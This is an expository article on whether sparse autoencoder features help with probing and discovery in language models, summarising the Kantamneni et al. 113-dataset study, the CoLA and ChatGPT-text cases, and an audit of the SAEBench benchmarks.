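The features of a trained autoencoder are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and have a person or a language model describe what those texts have in common. They can test the description by asking a second language model to predict, from the description alone, whether the feature will be active on new texts.

Automatic descriptions of features can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

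Human choices also affect which features an autoencoder learns. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lacked good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had them. A researcher who doesn't choose labels still chooses the training text, the number of features and the degree of sparsity. Even after these choices, an autoencoder often has no small set of features for a given concept. It isn't clear whether the autoencoder has missed the concept or the model doesn't represent it in the way people expect.

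The rebuilt states are also imperfect. When researchers replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with ones rebuilt from 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The part of each state lost in rebuilding may contain properties that no feature represents.

### A test on 113 datasets

Since nobody knows the true list of properties in a language model, researchers can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. Kantamneni and colleagues instead tested whether the autoencoder's features make better probes. They collected 113 datasets with two classes each, covering questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the reported results are for Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

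For each text, they took the hidden state at the last token and passed it through an existing autoencoder. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression on those. Training these probes required labels, although training the autoencoder had not. The baselines used the original hidden states and included logistic regression, a small neural network and three other standard classifiers.

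Trying many probes and reporting the best test score would favor whichever method had the most variants. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best AUC on validation data for each dataset and then recorded its AUC on the test data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an autoencoder probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower the test score when its good validation score is partly luck.

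The researchers expected autoencoders to be more useful when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw coordinates. They tested four difficult conditions:

| Condition | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without autoencoder probes |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent of examples positive | Best method with and without autoencoder probes |
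| Wrong labels | Up to 50 percent of training labels flipped | Autoencoder probe against logistic regression |
| Different test texts | Eight datasets, with changes such as translation or altered names | Autoencoder probe against logistic regression |

Autoencoder probes scored below ordinary logistic regression in all four conditions when averaged over the datasets. They scored higher on some individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no meaningful average gain at any number of examples or class ratio.

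The failure on different test texts had a clear cause in one case. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The feature was accurately named, but it represented an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, using the highest value of each feature across all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share dropped to 8.7 percent when they improved the baseline by combining tokens with learned attention weights, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

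Kantamneni and colleagues don't regard their results as a case against sparse autoencoders in general. They note that probing performance is only a proxy for how useful autoencoders are, and that even probes built on a model's true features might do little better than ordinary ones. More work on autoencoder probes might also make them outperform the baselines, although the researchers argue that the baselines would then deserve the same effort. They compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones scored slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

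### Discovery as a different aim

One can reply that these experiments test the detection of known properties with labelled examples, which is what supervised probes are designed for. Autoencoders may instead be meant to discover properties that nobody had thought to label.

The study contains two cases that partly support this reply. In one, a feature separated human texts from ChatGPT texts fairly well, but it was mainly active on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, which was a confound in the dataset.

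The other case involved CoLA, the collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. A feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar was also active on many sentences labelled as acceptable, and most of these turned out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Where the vote and the label differed, this single feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A probe trained on faulty labels can learn their errors, but a probe limited to one feature has little capacity to do so. The comparison assumes that the three language models are right about grammar.

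In both cases, however, the researchers later found the same thing with an ordinary probe. They ran the logistic regression that separates human from ChatGPT texts over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most to punctuation. They concede that autoencoders already have tools for browsing named features, and that an autoencoder splits a distinction into several features, while a probe gives only one direction.

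These discoveries also began with a labelled dataset, since the researchers used the labels to decide which features to examine. Finding a feature that reveals something new without using any labels would be a stronger case. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) discusses this possibility for science and cites promising results on protein models, but describes the overall record as mixed. It adds that such methods interpret the model and not the world, so a newly found feature may reflect a mistake the model has learned.

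### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

To improve autoencoders, researchers need to measure which ones are better. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for this purpose. He repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, followed the scores during training, and checked some of the tests on artificial data built from 16,384 known directions.

Two of the tests, which remove selected features and measure how this affects probes, failed badly. In some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained. One of them, which measures how well an autoencoder helps remove a misleading correlation, ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

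The test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable. Its score varied by only about 0.2 percent between repetitions, and it could distinguish very different autoencoders, though it had more trouble with small variations of one design. On the artificial data, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy in a similar probing test, although some matched the true directions much more closely than others. Autoencoders with similarly high probing scores may therefore still differ in the features they have learned.

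The audit does not undermine Kantamneni and colleagues' main result, because they compared probes on held-out examples and did not rely on the two faulty tests. The audit is less helpful for judging discovery. The test of automatic descriptions comes closest to doing that, but Chanin could not compare it with known directions, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

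Chanin also cites two findings that weaken the case for discovery. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30 percent of their features. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that random features did as well as trained ones on automatic descriptions, probing and edits to the model's output. A clear description is therefore not enough to show that a feature belongs to the model. The evidence would be stronger if the same feature appeared in several autoencoders and random features did not give equally convincing descriptions. Once the feature has a name, researchers can also collect labelled examples of it and train an ordinary probe for comparison.
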